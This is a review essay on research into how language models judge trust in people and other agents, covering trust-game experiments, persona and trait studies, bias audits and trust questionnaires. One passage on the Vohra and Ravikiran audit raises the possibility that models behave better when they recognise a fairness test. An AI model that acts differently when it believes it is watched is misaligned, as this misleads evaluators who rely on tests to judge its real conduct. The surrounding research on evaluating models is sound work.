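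Overreaction of this kind could make a model appear to have a two-peaked prior when it doesn't. Suppose a model sees trustees who returned 60 per cent and predicts 65 per cent for the next one. The next five trustees then return about 65 per cent, the model predicts 70 per cent, and the chain climbs towards 100 per cent. If the model also overreacts to low returns, other chains sink towards 0. Yan and colleagues suggest that the two peaks in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B reflect a mixture of strategies. Overreaction is a plausible alternative, because Samanta and colleagues' models also came from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. It isn't certain, because Samanta and colleagues read the probabilities of heads directly from the model, whereas Yan and colleagues had the model write down a number.

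The proof also requires the model to draw a random answer from its updated beliefs, so Yan and colleagues set the temperature to 1. Yet they describe the answer as the mean of those beliefs. If a model always reports the mean, its chains still settle around the right average but vary too little.

An observer with exactly the human prior who always reported the mean would give answers with a standard deviation of about 0.078 instead of 0.114, and would therefore diverge from people by about 0.12. GPT-4.1's divergence of 0.130 could therefore come largely from how it chooses its answers. Conversely, a model that always reported the mean of a prior with a standard deviation of 0.16 would wrongly appear to match the human 0.114.

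Yan and colleagues checked the result by having GPT-4.1 play the trustee. They showed it one earlier exchange, asked it to decide how much to return, and used the Beta-Binomial model to predict its decisions from three priors. The typical error was 0.161 with a uniform prior (every return ratio equally likely), 0.127 with the human prior, and 0.119 with the prior recovered from GPT-4.1's chains.

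The recovered prior predicted GPT-4.1's play clearly better than the uniform prior did, but only slightly better than the human prior. This is a weak test, because GPT-4.1's prior was the most similar to people's, so the two priors make similar predictions. GPT-5.2 would have been a better choice. If GPT-5.2's lower prior had predicted its play much better than the human prior did, the chains would have shown something specific to that model.

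### What the prior is about

The chains measure a model's predictions about other people rather than its own disposition. Yan and colleagues present their work as a study of how far language models repay trust, but only the check on GPT-4.1 put a model in the trustee's place. The prompt also describes the game openly, so a model that had memorised the published average of about 37 per cent could use it.

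Johnson and Mislin had only the average return from each study, not the returns of individual players, as they explain in *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of their meta-analysis. The human distribution's standard deviation of 0.114 is therefore almost certainly the spread between studies.

Individuals differ much more. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, had 7,236 people in six countries play a trust game in which trustees could also give away their own starting money. When the trustor sent 5 of their 10 units, the trustee had 25 units available. The amount returned then had a standard deviation of about 5 units in each country, or 0.2 as a share of what was available. Returns peaked at 5 units, which let the trustor break even, and at 10, which left both players with 15. A prior with two peaks could therefore still resemble how people behave.

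Study averages do suit Yan and colleagues' prompt in one respect. The five exchanges involve five different trustees, all simulated with the same r, so the model has to estimate the group's average return, which is also what varies from study to study. GPT-4.1's close match is evidence that it estimates group averages realistically. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can estimate how much individual strangers differ, which matters more to a trustor who meets only one.

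People's expectations can also differ from what trustees actually return. Kovacs and colleagues asked participants how much they expected to get back after sending 5 units. Americans expected 9.2 units, which is what American trustees returned. Japanese participants expected only 7.4, although Japanese trustees returned 8.9. A model that predicted Japanese trustees accurately would therefore predict a higher return than Japanese trustors did. Yan and colleagues compared the models only with what people return, so their results show how accurate the models are but not whether the models make the same mistakes as people.

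Expectations also don't fully determine how much anyone sends. In Kovacs and colleagues' data, expected repayment accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in the amount sent, while giving in a dictator game, considered separately, accounted for about 12 per cent. The link can be weak in language models too. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, copies trained to see AI users as exploitative expected $13.20 back from a transfer of $10, slightly more than the $12.60 expected by copies trained to see users as helpful. But the first group sent an unfamiliar person only $1.10, while the second sent $3.40.

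GPT-4.1 may show the same gap. Its expectations were the most humanlike of the 20 models', but in Huang and colleagues' comparison, its moves as a trustor were less humanlike than those of the four newer models listed earlier.

### Warmth and competence

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the neutral description of the trustor with a persona, such as a doctor, an AI, Elon Musk or Mahatma Gandhi, and ran the chains again on GPT-4.1. The average predicted return ratio ranged from 0.298 to 0.447, depending on which persona would get the money back.

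To explain the differences, they turned to a theory associated with the psychologist Susan Fiske, which holds that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they are able). They wrote four artificial personas that combined high or low warmth with high or low competence, and fitted this equation to GPT-4.1's predictions:

return ratio = 0.184 + 0.161 × warmth + 0.017 × competence + 0.086 × warmth × competence

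Warmth and competence are each 0 when low and 1 when high, so the equation gives four values:

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Low warmth | 0.184 | 0.201 |
| High warmth | 0.345 | 0.448 |

Warmth had much the larger effect. Competence made almost no difference for a cold trustor but added about 0.10 for a warm one.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the equation also worked for the realistic personas. They asked GPT-4.1 to rate each one's warmth and competence from 0 to 1. It gave Gandhi 0.95 for warmth and 0.90 for competence, so the predicted return ratio is

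0.184 + 0.161 × 0.95 + 0.017 × 0.90 + 0.086 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.43.

Musk's ratings were 0.40 and 0.99, which give a predicted ratio of 0.30. If each sent $10, the equation predicts that Gandhi would get back about $12.80 and Musk about $9. Across all the realistic personas, the predictions explained 81 per cent of the variation in the ratios from the chains (R² = 0.81).

This is a good result for an equation fitted to only four artificial personas. But GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the return ratios, so the fit shows that its judgments are consistent with each other, not that people would rate Musk or Gandhi the same way or repay them accordingly. Yan and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect human ones, since GPT-4.1's prior was close to people's. But a match for anonymous players doesn't guarantee a match for described ones, and the study had no human data on the personas.

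Wealth might explain part of the pattern. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates are all billionaires, and a trustee might keep more of the money because they don't need it, however warm he thinks they are. Adding the trustor's wealth to the descriptions would separate the effect of wealth from that of perceived warmth.

The small effect of competence doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would ignore ability when deciding whom to trust. In Mayer and colleagues' theory, ability matters because the trustor depends on the trustee to do something well. Here the personas describe the trustor, who has already sent her money, and her skill gives the trustee little reason to repay her.

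## Judging described people: ability, benevolence and integrity

Skill hardly matters for a trustee in the trust game, who only has to hand back money, but a babysitter's skill matters a great deal, as do her kindness and honesty. In a 2026 study in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, Lerman and Dover tested whether language models weigh these qualities as people do. They described people to five models and asked how much the models would trust them.

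*The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), a statement from Hebrew University, where both researchers work, reports that the models, like the human participants, favored competent, honest and well-intentioned people. It also describes the models' judgments as more rigid than people's, often more extreme, and more consistently biased. The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others.

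### Five scenarios

The models responded to five scenarios involving a manager, a loan, a donation, a trip guide and a babysitter. In the manager scenario, they answered questions about how much they trusted a boss. In the loan and donation scenarios, they said how much money they would lend to a small-business owner or donate to the founder of a nonprofit.

Each description presented the person's competence (Lerman and Dover's word for ability), benevolence and integrity as either high or low, which gives eight kinds of person. The descriptions also varied in age, gender and religion. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations. If these were spread evenly, there would be 1,728 for each model in each scenario, including 216 for each kind of person. About 1,000 people made the same kinds of judgment.

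Each simulation was a single session with several stages, in which the model read the description, made the decision and rated the person on the three traits. For example, it might read about a loan applicant who seemed skilled and honest but indifferent to other people, decide how much to lend her, and rate her competence, benevolence and integrity. The researchers therefore had two measures of each trait, the level they had written into the description and the model's rating.

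The five models included versions of ChatGPT and of Google's Gemini. The Gemini version differed between some scenarios, so if Gemini behaved differently with a babysitter than with a borrower, the version could be why. Lerman and Dover first reported the simulations in April 2025, so all the models are older than that.

### Whether the descriptions registered

A manager's dishonesty can't affect a rater's trust if the rater doesn't notice it. Experimenters therefore check that people described as high on a trait get higher ratings on it than people described as low. In the manager scenario, the gaps between high and low on the three traits were 3.58, 3.29 and 3.22 points for the models, compared with 1.57, 1.49 and 1.28 for human raters. These gaps show how strongly the descriptions affected ratings of the traits, not how much they affected trust.

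On average, the models' gaps were 2.3 times as large as people's. Some participants probably skimmed the descriptions, which would narrow the human gaps, but skimming is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If attentive people rated the managers exactly as the models did, 57 per cent of participants would have had to ignore the descriptions completely to reduce the average gap from 3.36 points to 1.45.

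Other studies have found the same exaggeration. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models and 198 people rate how likable six described employees were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models ranked the employees in nearly the same order as people did, but their ratings were further apart. In one version of the descriptions, the gap between the ratings of the attractive and unattractive employees was 4.01 points for the models and 2.78 for people.

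### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence the judgment of each separate quality. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives figures from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had studied how officers rated their men. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and his ratings of their intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his ratings of their physique and at 0.64 with his ratings of their character. Intelligence and physique are surely not that closely related, so the judge was probably rating how much he approved of each cadet.

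*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses the psychologist William Cooper's wider definition of a halo as any correlation between ratings of attributes that are in fact independent. Lerman and Dover's descriptions suit this definition well because they were designed to vary competence, benevolence and integrity independently. A rater who took each description literally would therefore give uncorrelated ratings of the three traits.

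The models fit Mayer and colleagues' theory, which treats ability, benevolence and integrity as separable, more closely than people did. They largely kept the three traits apart, scoring them "almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet", according to Hebrew University. People merged the traits, so that a manager described as kind also seemed more honest and more able.

People aren't necessarily wrong to merge integrity and benevolence. Outside an experiment, someone who is honest with customers may well be kind to employees too, and people who expect this will infer a little kindness from a description of honesty. The expectation misleads them only because the researchers deliberately removed the connection between the two traits.

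Some of the apparent halo may also come from pooling many people's answers. Some raters are generous and give everybody high marks, while others are severe. Suppose that every participant kept the traits perfectly apart, with a gap of 1.45 points between high and low, but that participants' general generosity varied with a standard deviation of one point. In the pooled data, any two traits would have a correlation of

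1² ÷ (0.725² + 1²) = 0.66,

although nobody had shown any halo at all. (Here 0.725 is half of 1.45, the distance of the high and low ratings from the middle.) Repeated runs of a single model have no such differences in generosity, so the same calculation gives a correlation of zero. To remove the problem, researchers could have each participant rate several described people and subtract that participant's average before calculating anything.

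Work on essay marking shows that such comparisons can depend on whether models and people judge the same material by the same criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo, the extent to which an essay's marks on separate criteria move together for reasons other than its overall quality. In the first comparison, the models and the trained human markers had graded different essays on different criteria, and the models seemed to show at least as much halo as people. When both graded the same essays on the same criteria, the models showed less. On one set of essays, their median halo was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. The second result agrees with Lerman and Dover's, but Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

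### Benevolence

Merged ratings also make it hard to say how much each trait contributes to trust, which matters most for benevolence. Hebrew University lists good intentions among the things that both people and models rewarded, but singles out competence and integrity when it summarizes what the two have in common. Both statements can be true because a trait can be clearly correlated with trust and still have a small coefficient in a regression.

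A raw correlation shows whether people who seem kind also get more trust. A regression coefficient shows whether kindness makes a difference between people who seem equally honest and equally able. With two traits, and all the measures on a common scale, the coefficient for benevolence is

(benevolence's correlation with trust − integrity's correlation with trust × correlation between the two traits) ÷ (1 − correlation between the two traits, squared).

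The two raters below are invented. Trust has the same raw correlations with the traits for both raters, but one distinguishes between the traits and the other merges them.

| | Traits kept apart | Traits merged |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between benevolence and integrity | 0 | 0.80 |
| Benevolence's correlation with trust | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrity's correlation with trust | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Coefficient for benevolence** | **0.50** | **0.06** |
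| **Coefficient for integrity** | **0.60** | **0.56** |

When the ratings are merged, the coefficient for benevolence falls almost to zero, although benevolence is as closely correlated with trust as before. Integrity has a slightly higher correlation with trust, so its coefficient reflects most of what the two traits share. A small change in the data could reverse this. A low coefficient for benevolence is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about kindness, but it is much stronger evidence about a model that distinguishes the two traits.

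Researchers can avoid the difficulty by replacing the ratings with the levels written into the descriptions. Those levels are uncorrelated by design, so the coefficient for benevolence is the average difference in trust between people described as kind and those described as unkind.

Neither statistic can be compared with the large weight that GPT-4.1 gave to warmth in Yan and colleagues' game predictions, because the warm person in those games was the trustor.

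### Whether the models are more rigid

The three traits explained the models' decisions much better than people's, especially when money was involved. In the loan and donation scenarios, the amounts people gave had little to do with how the researchers described the recipient, whereas the models' decisions followed the traits closely in most of the scenarios. In comments to Hebrew University, Valeria Lerman described the human participants as "messy and holistic" and the models as cleaner and more systematic.

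But we should expect a model to have a higher R² (the share of variation explained) than people even if it copies the average person perfectly. Suppose people lend an average of $6,000 to applicants described as trustworthy and $4,000 to the others. People also differ in how much they lend in general, with a standard deviation of $2,000, and the same person's answers vary by $500 from day to day. A model that copied the average person would also lend $2,000 more to applicants described as trustworthy, and its answers could vary as much from day to day, but they would not include the variation between people because they all come from one model.

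| | People | Copy of the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the traits | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Standard deviation between persons | $2,000 | $0 |
| Standard deviation of repeated answers | $500 | $500 |
| **R²** | **0.19** | **0.80** |

The traits are worth exactly as much in both columns. The copy looks four times as systematic only because its sample contains one mind.

This should matter most for loans and donations, since people's ideas of a reasonable sum vary with their income and habits. If the standard deviation between people were $5,000, the human R² would fall to 0.04, and people would seem to ignore the traits even though they would still be lending trustworthy applicants $2,000 more. Lerman and Dover acknowledge among the study's limitations that they compared repeated runs of a model with a varied group of people.

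Brousse and Radpour (2026) state in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* that runs of one model vary around a single fixed judgment, while people vary because they interpret things differently. They asked 108 people and the open model Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from a single sentence. For example, if even Mike can bake a cake, he is presumably a poor cook, but if only Mike can bake it, he must be a good one. The model answered each question 20 times. For the sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31 out of 5, while the model always answered 5. Raising the temperature hardly changed the model's answers because it assigned nearly all of the probability to one number.

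A low R² also doesn't show that people judge holistically. If half the participants judged by honesty alone and the other half by skill alone, and everyone applied their rule without exception, a regression on the pooled answers would still explain only half of the variation, because it fits one set of weights to both groups.

A fair comparison would therefore start with the size of the effects, in dollars or points, because differences between people don't inflate or shrink it. It could also compare averages with averages. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, any two people agreed only moderately about the described employees (0.56 and 0.53 in the two versions, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they averaged over all the participants, the correlation between people and models was 0.98. The study used only six employees, chosen to be clearly likable, clearly unlikable or in between, which makes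 a high correlation easier to reach. Still, comparing single human answers with a model's would have made the two look far less alike.

To test rigidity, researchers would have to ask each participant about all eight kinds of person, preferably more than once, and calculate a separate R² for each participant. In the lending example, every participant would have an R² of 0.80, the same as the copy. A model with a higher R² than nearly all the participants would be more rigid than people in a way that pooling couldn't explain.

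Giving the model many personas would be cheaper, but it adds realistic variation only if the personas differ in the way people do. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) points out that short profiles leave out most of the personal history that makes people different, and proposes measuring the variation among participants separately.

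"Rule-based" could also mean that the models add up points. A points system gives a skilled babysitter the same bonus whether or not she is honest. A parent might instead refuse a dishonest babysitter however skilled she is, so that skill matters only among honest candidates. The eight kinds of person are enough to distinguish these two methods, because they allow the effect of skill to be compared at each level of honesty. The spreadsheet comparison can't be justified by a difference in R², but it would be justified if the models turned out to add points while people refused dishonest candidates.

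Averages provide good evidence that the models are more extreme, but whether they are also more rigid remains largely untested.

### Same-session answers and the trust literature

The models' close fit to the theory has two other possible explanations. One is that each model rated the traits and made its decision in the same session. The first answer stays in the prompt when the model gives the second, so after rating someone as dishonest, a model may be more likely to distrust him because that is consistent with its earlier answer. Lerman and Dover also list this as a limitation.

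Sunkavalli's essay study suggests how large such an effect can be. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when the models marked each criterion in a separate session instead of all together. Trust and trait ratings would probably also match somewhat less closely in separate sessions. But the pull towards consistency can't have been overwhelming in Lerman and Dover's experiments, because it should have drawn the three trait ratings together too, and the models kept those distinct. It also can't have affected the levels written into the descriptions, since the researchers set them before the session began.

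The other explanation is that the models' training data included the theory and its questionnaire. A model could have learned from textbooks that people trust those who are able, benevolent and honest, and simply applied that.

Consistent with this suspicion, Lerman and Dover found that trust followed the traits most closely in newer models and in scenarios common in the research literature. But these scenarios may also be the clearest, and newer models are generally better at picking up what a description is meant to convey, so either explanation could account for the result.

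Tests for memorized text could show whether a model has memorized a questionnaire, but not whether it has absorbed the idea behind the questionnaire, which it could do without memorizing any sentences. Sunkavalli ran such a test on essays, giving models the first 150 words of each to see whether they could continue it word for word, and compared the results with those for newly invented essays that no model could have seen. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection showed signs of memorization.

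A better test would describe conduct without using the theory's vocabulary. For example, the model might read that a babysitter once drove back across town to return the change from a grocery trip, rather than that she has high integrity. If the three traits still predicted the model's trust separately, it would at least have recognized them without being told. Lerman and Dover suggest that the models may be mapping descriptive words to judgments. If so, the fit should be worse on this test.

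### Age, gender and religion

Lerman and Dover varied age, gender and religion independently of the other details in the descriptions, so they could test whether these traits changed the models' decisions about otherwise identical people. The traits did change decisions in several cases, mainly those about money. Older people often received more favorable loans or donations, although some results went the other way. Religion also affected the amounts, and gender affected some models' decisions in some scenarios. Elsewhere, the demographic details predicted little. The biases also differed between models. According to Hebrew University, one model sometimes favored a trait that another penalized.

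Yaniv Dover told the university that the models' biases could be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. But the models' answers vary little, which inflates statistical significance, as Lin warned. In the lending example, with 864 simulated decisions about men and 864 about women, a difference of about $50 would be statistically significant for the model. In a sample of 200 people, half judging men and half judging women, the difference would have to reach about $570. A model that discriminated by $60 would therefore appear biased, even though people who discriminated by $300 would not. Comparisons between models and people should use the sizes of the differences, with their margins of error, rather than lists of significant effects.

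Newer models show much less bias in some tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests concerned job applications, loans and emergency patients. Versions of the same request differed only in the person's name, which suggested their race and gender. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. For example, Black job applicants received ratings 0.05 points higher than white ones, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic detail.

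Similarly, Mahmud and colleagues found that changing an employee's name and pronouns had no significant effect on likability, either for the models or for people.

These results don't overturn Lerman and Dover's. Vohra and Ravikiran tested race and gender, not age or religion, and they used names, which are a weaker signal than a plain statement. They also asked for ratings from 1 to 5 instead of sums of money. A slight preference is less likely to show in such a rating than in a loan, where a model can easily give one applicant a few hundred dollars more than another.

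Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models sets of candidates who were identical except for their names, and later asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request. The models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They also ranked all such candidates equal, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. Lerman and Dover described one person at a time, which makes the purpose less obvious, though mentioning the applicant's religion in a loan application still hints at it.

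The wording of the question can matter as much as the model. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios, each about two equally qualified people whose race, gender, class or age was stated openly, and asked six models both who was likely to be chosen and who should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally 55 percentage points more often, on average, when deciding than when predicting, and Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much the same way. Their predictions evidently reflected the discrimination expected in the world rather than how they would decide themselves. GPT-5.5 showed little or no such difference, and in some areas its predictions were slightly more even-handed than its decisions.

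Lerman and Dover asked the models to make the decisions themselves. That question suits a bank that uses a model to set loan amounts, but not a social scientist studying how human lenders treat applicants of different ages.

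## Questionnaires set against decisions

In Lerman and Dover's study, models rated people and made decisions about them in a single session. Other researchers have given models questionnaires about trust and compared the answers with what the same models do in a separate task. The answers often don't match the behavior, but the link between the two is also loose in people.

### What makes a scale valid

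Psychologists test a new scale in two main ways. People should answer its items consistently, because the items should all measure the same thing, and the total score should predict behavior. Evans and Revelle (2008), in *Survey and behavioral measurements of interpersonal trust*, did both for a trust scale with seven items. More than 8,000 people answered samples of the items online, and the average correlation between two items was 0.28. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, combines this figure with the number of items:

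alpha = (7 × 0.28) ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.28) = 0.73

Psychologists usually accept an alpha above about 0.7. Evans and Revelle then had 90 students play the trust game, and the scale predicted how trustingly they behaved.

A trust scale that works in one population may not work in another. *Towards a psychometrically sound and culturally invariant measure of propensity to trust* (2025) reports a lack of evidence that existing scales work the same way across cultures, and tests a new one on 2,786 working adults in 30 countries. A scale that psychologists need to check before using it in another country certainly needs checking before they use it on a language model.

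A model can answer a questionnaire consistently without describing its own behavior accurately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers formed five groups, each with an alpha of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' writing was only 0.09. Because these items were about chatbot behaviors, the use of questions written for people is not the only cause of the gap.

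Training could also inflate a model's trust score. Developers train assistants to give helpful, cooperative answers, so a model may agree that it gives others the benefit of the doubt only because saying so sounds kind.

The wording of the items makes this worse. *Development and validation of a propensity to trust scale* (Frazier, Johnson and Fainshmidt, 2013) presents a 12-item scale on which agreement always means more trust, with items such as "I am seldom wary of others" and "My tendency to trust others is high". On Evans and Revelle's seven items, which include "Find it hard to forgive others", agreement always means less trust. A model that agreed with everything would therefore get the highest possible trust score on the first scale and the lowest on the second. Mixing the two kinds of item would cancel out a tendency to agree with everything, but not a tendency to sound kind, because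 a kind-sounding model would agree with the trusting items and deny that it finds forgiveness hard.

### Nineteen models choose whom to rely on

Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, gave Frazier and colleagues' scale to 19 models and then had them decide whom to entrust with various jobs. Six were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and five were Claude models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others were three Llama models, three Qwen models, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-mini. All 19 date from 2025 or earlier.

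Each model answered every item ten times on a scale from 1 to 7. The average scores were high and close together, except for Llama-2-7B, which scored much lower. Plebe attributes the high scores to training that rewards agreeable answers. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't show it. The human average on this scale is 5.03, near the middle of the models' averages, so most models described themselves as about as trusting as people do, or slightly more.

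In the decision task, the model manages a team of six agents at a fire, on a farm or in a school. The program offers it one agent at a time for a job, and the model accepts or refuses. Each agent has hidden levels of capability, reliability and willingness, which are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Each job gives these qualities hidden weights of 1, 2 and 4 in some order. For a job with weights of 1, 2 and 4, two of the agents would score:

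- levels 0, 1 and 2: (1 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 10
- levels 2, 1 and 0: (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (4 × 0) = 4

An agent that scores 8 or more succeeds at least 97 per cent of the time, while one that scores 6 or less succeeds at most 3 per cent of the time. (No agent can score 7.) The model reads descriptions of the jobs and results and keeps written notes on each agent, but it never sees these numbers.

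The models' decisions differed far more than their questionnaire answers:

| Model | Offers accepted | Difference between the highest and lowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74% | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 2 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 19 points |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 17 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 12 points |

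Llama-2-7B had the lowest questionnaire score but accepted the most agents. Qwen2.5-7B had one of the highest scores but accepted few. Plebe concludes that the questionnaire doesn't predict how readily a model delegates.

The acceptance rate, however, depends on judgment as well as trust. Three of the six agents suit any given job, so a perfect judge would accept about half of the offers, or slightly more. GPT-4o-mini's 49 per cent may therefore reflect good judgment rather than a moderate disposition to trust. Plebe treats a rate that stays the same across the three settings as a sign of a baseline tendency, but a perfect judge's rate would stay the same too, because every setting has the same mix of agents and jobs. Stability is better evidence of such a tendency in Llama-2-7B and Phi-3-mini, whose rates are far from half.

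Llama-2-7B often accepted unsuitable agents, which most models rarely did, but it still made some use of the evidence. It accepted 74 per cent of its offers overall. If half of the offers involved suitable agents and it accepted all of those, it must have accepted 48 per cent of the unsuitable ones. About 68 per cent of its assignments would then have succeeded, close to the 70 per cent that Plebe reports, whereas a model that ignored the evidence would have succeeded only half the time. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, often refused every agent, which counted as a failure, and completed the fewest jobs.

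With full notes in memory, every model accepted suitable agents more often than unsuitable ones. Plebe reran the task with notes that gave only a general impression of each agent, without its results on particular jobs. The models then accepted far fewer agents, and many hardly distinguished suitable agents from unsuitable ones. This is understandable because every agent suits exactly three of the six jobs, so a general verdict such as "fairly dependable" fits all of them equally well.

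The full notes also make the comparison with the questionnaire less fair. Before the first decision, the program shows the model how every agent does on every job, which leaves less room for a general propensity to trust to affect its choices. One of Frazier and colleagues' items describes trusting new acquaintances until they prove untrustworthy. If a model agreed with this item and then refused an agent that had already failed at the job, its decision would be consistent with its answer.

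### Small talk, money and persuasion

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tried to increase one model's trust in another and measured the result in three ways. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model always playing both trustor and trustee. There were 24 conditions, including variations. In some, the trustee made friendly conversation first. In others, the prompt contained an invented conversation, for instance between gaming friends, or an instruction describing the trustee as someone like a trusted confidant. Others combined an instruction with real conversation.

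The questionnaire was an 18-question version of a scale that the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues designed for couples. It covers dependability, faith and predictability, with questions such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" The trustee asks the questions about itself, so a trustor that has just had a pleasant chat with it may answer politely. Half of the questions are negative, so a model can't get a high score by agreeing with everything.

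The investment measure used 12 questions, each with stakes of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In one, the trustee says that it can give back up to five times whatever it receives, with a limit of $10, and asks, "How much would you like to give me?"

To measure openness to persuasion, Buyl and colleagues had the trustee argue against the trustor's usual answer to a question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and counted how often the trustor changed its answer. The argument was the same in every condition. They used 434 yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of political figures.

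Averaging their published results for each kind of condition gives these changes, in percentage points, from a baseline without any trust-building:

| Condition | Faith score | Invested at $10 | Invested at $1,000 | Invested at $100,000 | Yes-or-no answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly conversation | +10.5 | +7.0 | −2.9 | −1.4 | +17.1 |
| Invented conversation | +8.8 | +9.0 | +4.5 | −2.6 | +13.0 |
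| Instruction | +3.3 | +11.1 | +10.0 | +7.8 | +11.9 |
| Instruction and conversation | +10.0 | +8.3 | −0.2 | −5.3 | +21.0 |

All 24 conditions increased investment at $10 and the number of yes-or-no answers changed, and 23 of them raised the faith score. To that extent the measures agree. Buyl and colleagues then asked whether the conditions that raised one measure most also raised the others most, and calculated rank correlations across the 24 conditions:

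| Measures compared | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| The three questionnaire scales with each other | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| The three investment stakes with each other | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| The two persuasion tasks | 0.88 |
| Questionnaire and investment | −0.54 to −0.04 |
| Questionnaire and persuasion | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Investment and persuasion | −0.26 to −0.04 |

The paper concludes that asking models about their trust in each other may be misleading. The figures support this, but they don't show that trusting answers generally go with distrustful conduct. With 24 conditions, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.40 to be statistically significant. Of the 15 correlations between the questionnaire and the other two measures, only two are that large, and both involve the $1,000 investments.

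Those two correlations probably arise because conversation raised the faith score more, while instructions raised the $1,000 investments more. Many people would also be suspicious of a stranger who chatted pleasantly for a few minutes and then asked for $1,000.

Some of the investment questions also don't measure trust. In two, the trustor only states how much money it would like to give away or share. In another, both players put money into a project that doubles the total and splits it equally. The trustor gets back every dollar it puts in whatever the other player does, so it takes no risk. In a fourth, the project multiplies the total by five, and the trustor gains from investing even if the other player puts in nothing.

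The persuasion results have a similar weakness, because one instruction told the trustor that it was "open to persuasion". But the friendly conversations contained no such instruction and still increased the share of changed answers by 17 points. Small talk made the models easier to persuade with the same argument, which is a reason to worry about agents that receive messages from strangers.

### Comparison with the gap in people

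Glaeser and colleagues found almost no link between students' answers to most of their attitude questions and the amounts the students sent, but later studies have found one. *Trusting the trust game* (2021) reports a significant positive link in a representative British sample. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, 275 people played 16 trust games every two days for three weeks. Their behavior varied considerably while their questionnaire answers stayed stable, but the two were still significantly associated. Sofianos (2022), in *Self-reported & revealed trust*, found a link only under some conditions. In humans, then, the link between questionnaire answers and behavior is usually positive but weak.

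Finding no correlation in a small group of models is compatible with that pattern. Even if questionnaire scores and acceptance rates had zero correlation across Plebe's 19 models, the true correlation could still plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45. Plebe relies on contrasts between individual models instead of a correlation across all of them. The contrast between Llama-2-7B's questionnaire answers and its decisions is striking, but one model is weak evidence about models in general.

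In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from 2024 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model gave the expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. People in an earlier study also favored the expert on most tasks.

Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The study's regression implies that, on a typical task, the smaller models picked the better predictor about 78 per cent of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 31 per cent of the time when it was the human. People tend to do the opposite and avoid betting on algorithms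 after seeing them make mistakes, so these models bet differently from people even though their stated trust resembled people's.

The pattern had largely disappeared by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The smaller of these models picked the better human about 93 per cent of the time. Their trust ratings for experts and algorithms were roughly equal, though algorithms more often scored slightly higher. Bo and colleagues note that this may make newer models less suitable for simulating people, who still have the bias.

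Models can also misjudge the characters they play. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three open models how much people with various traits would send in the trust game, then had the models play 50 such people. All three correctly predicted how the amounts their personas sent would rank by openness to experience, but their estimates of how much openness mattered were off by more than half of the total variation in the amounts sent.

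### What a questionnaire score can support

A trust score shows how a model describes itself when asked particular questions. This is enough for a researcher simulating survey answers, if they match those of real respondents, but it doesn't show that one model will lend, delegate or believe more than another. A low score isn't reassuring either, as Llama-2-7B shows.

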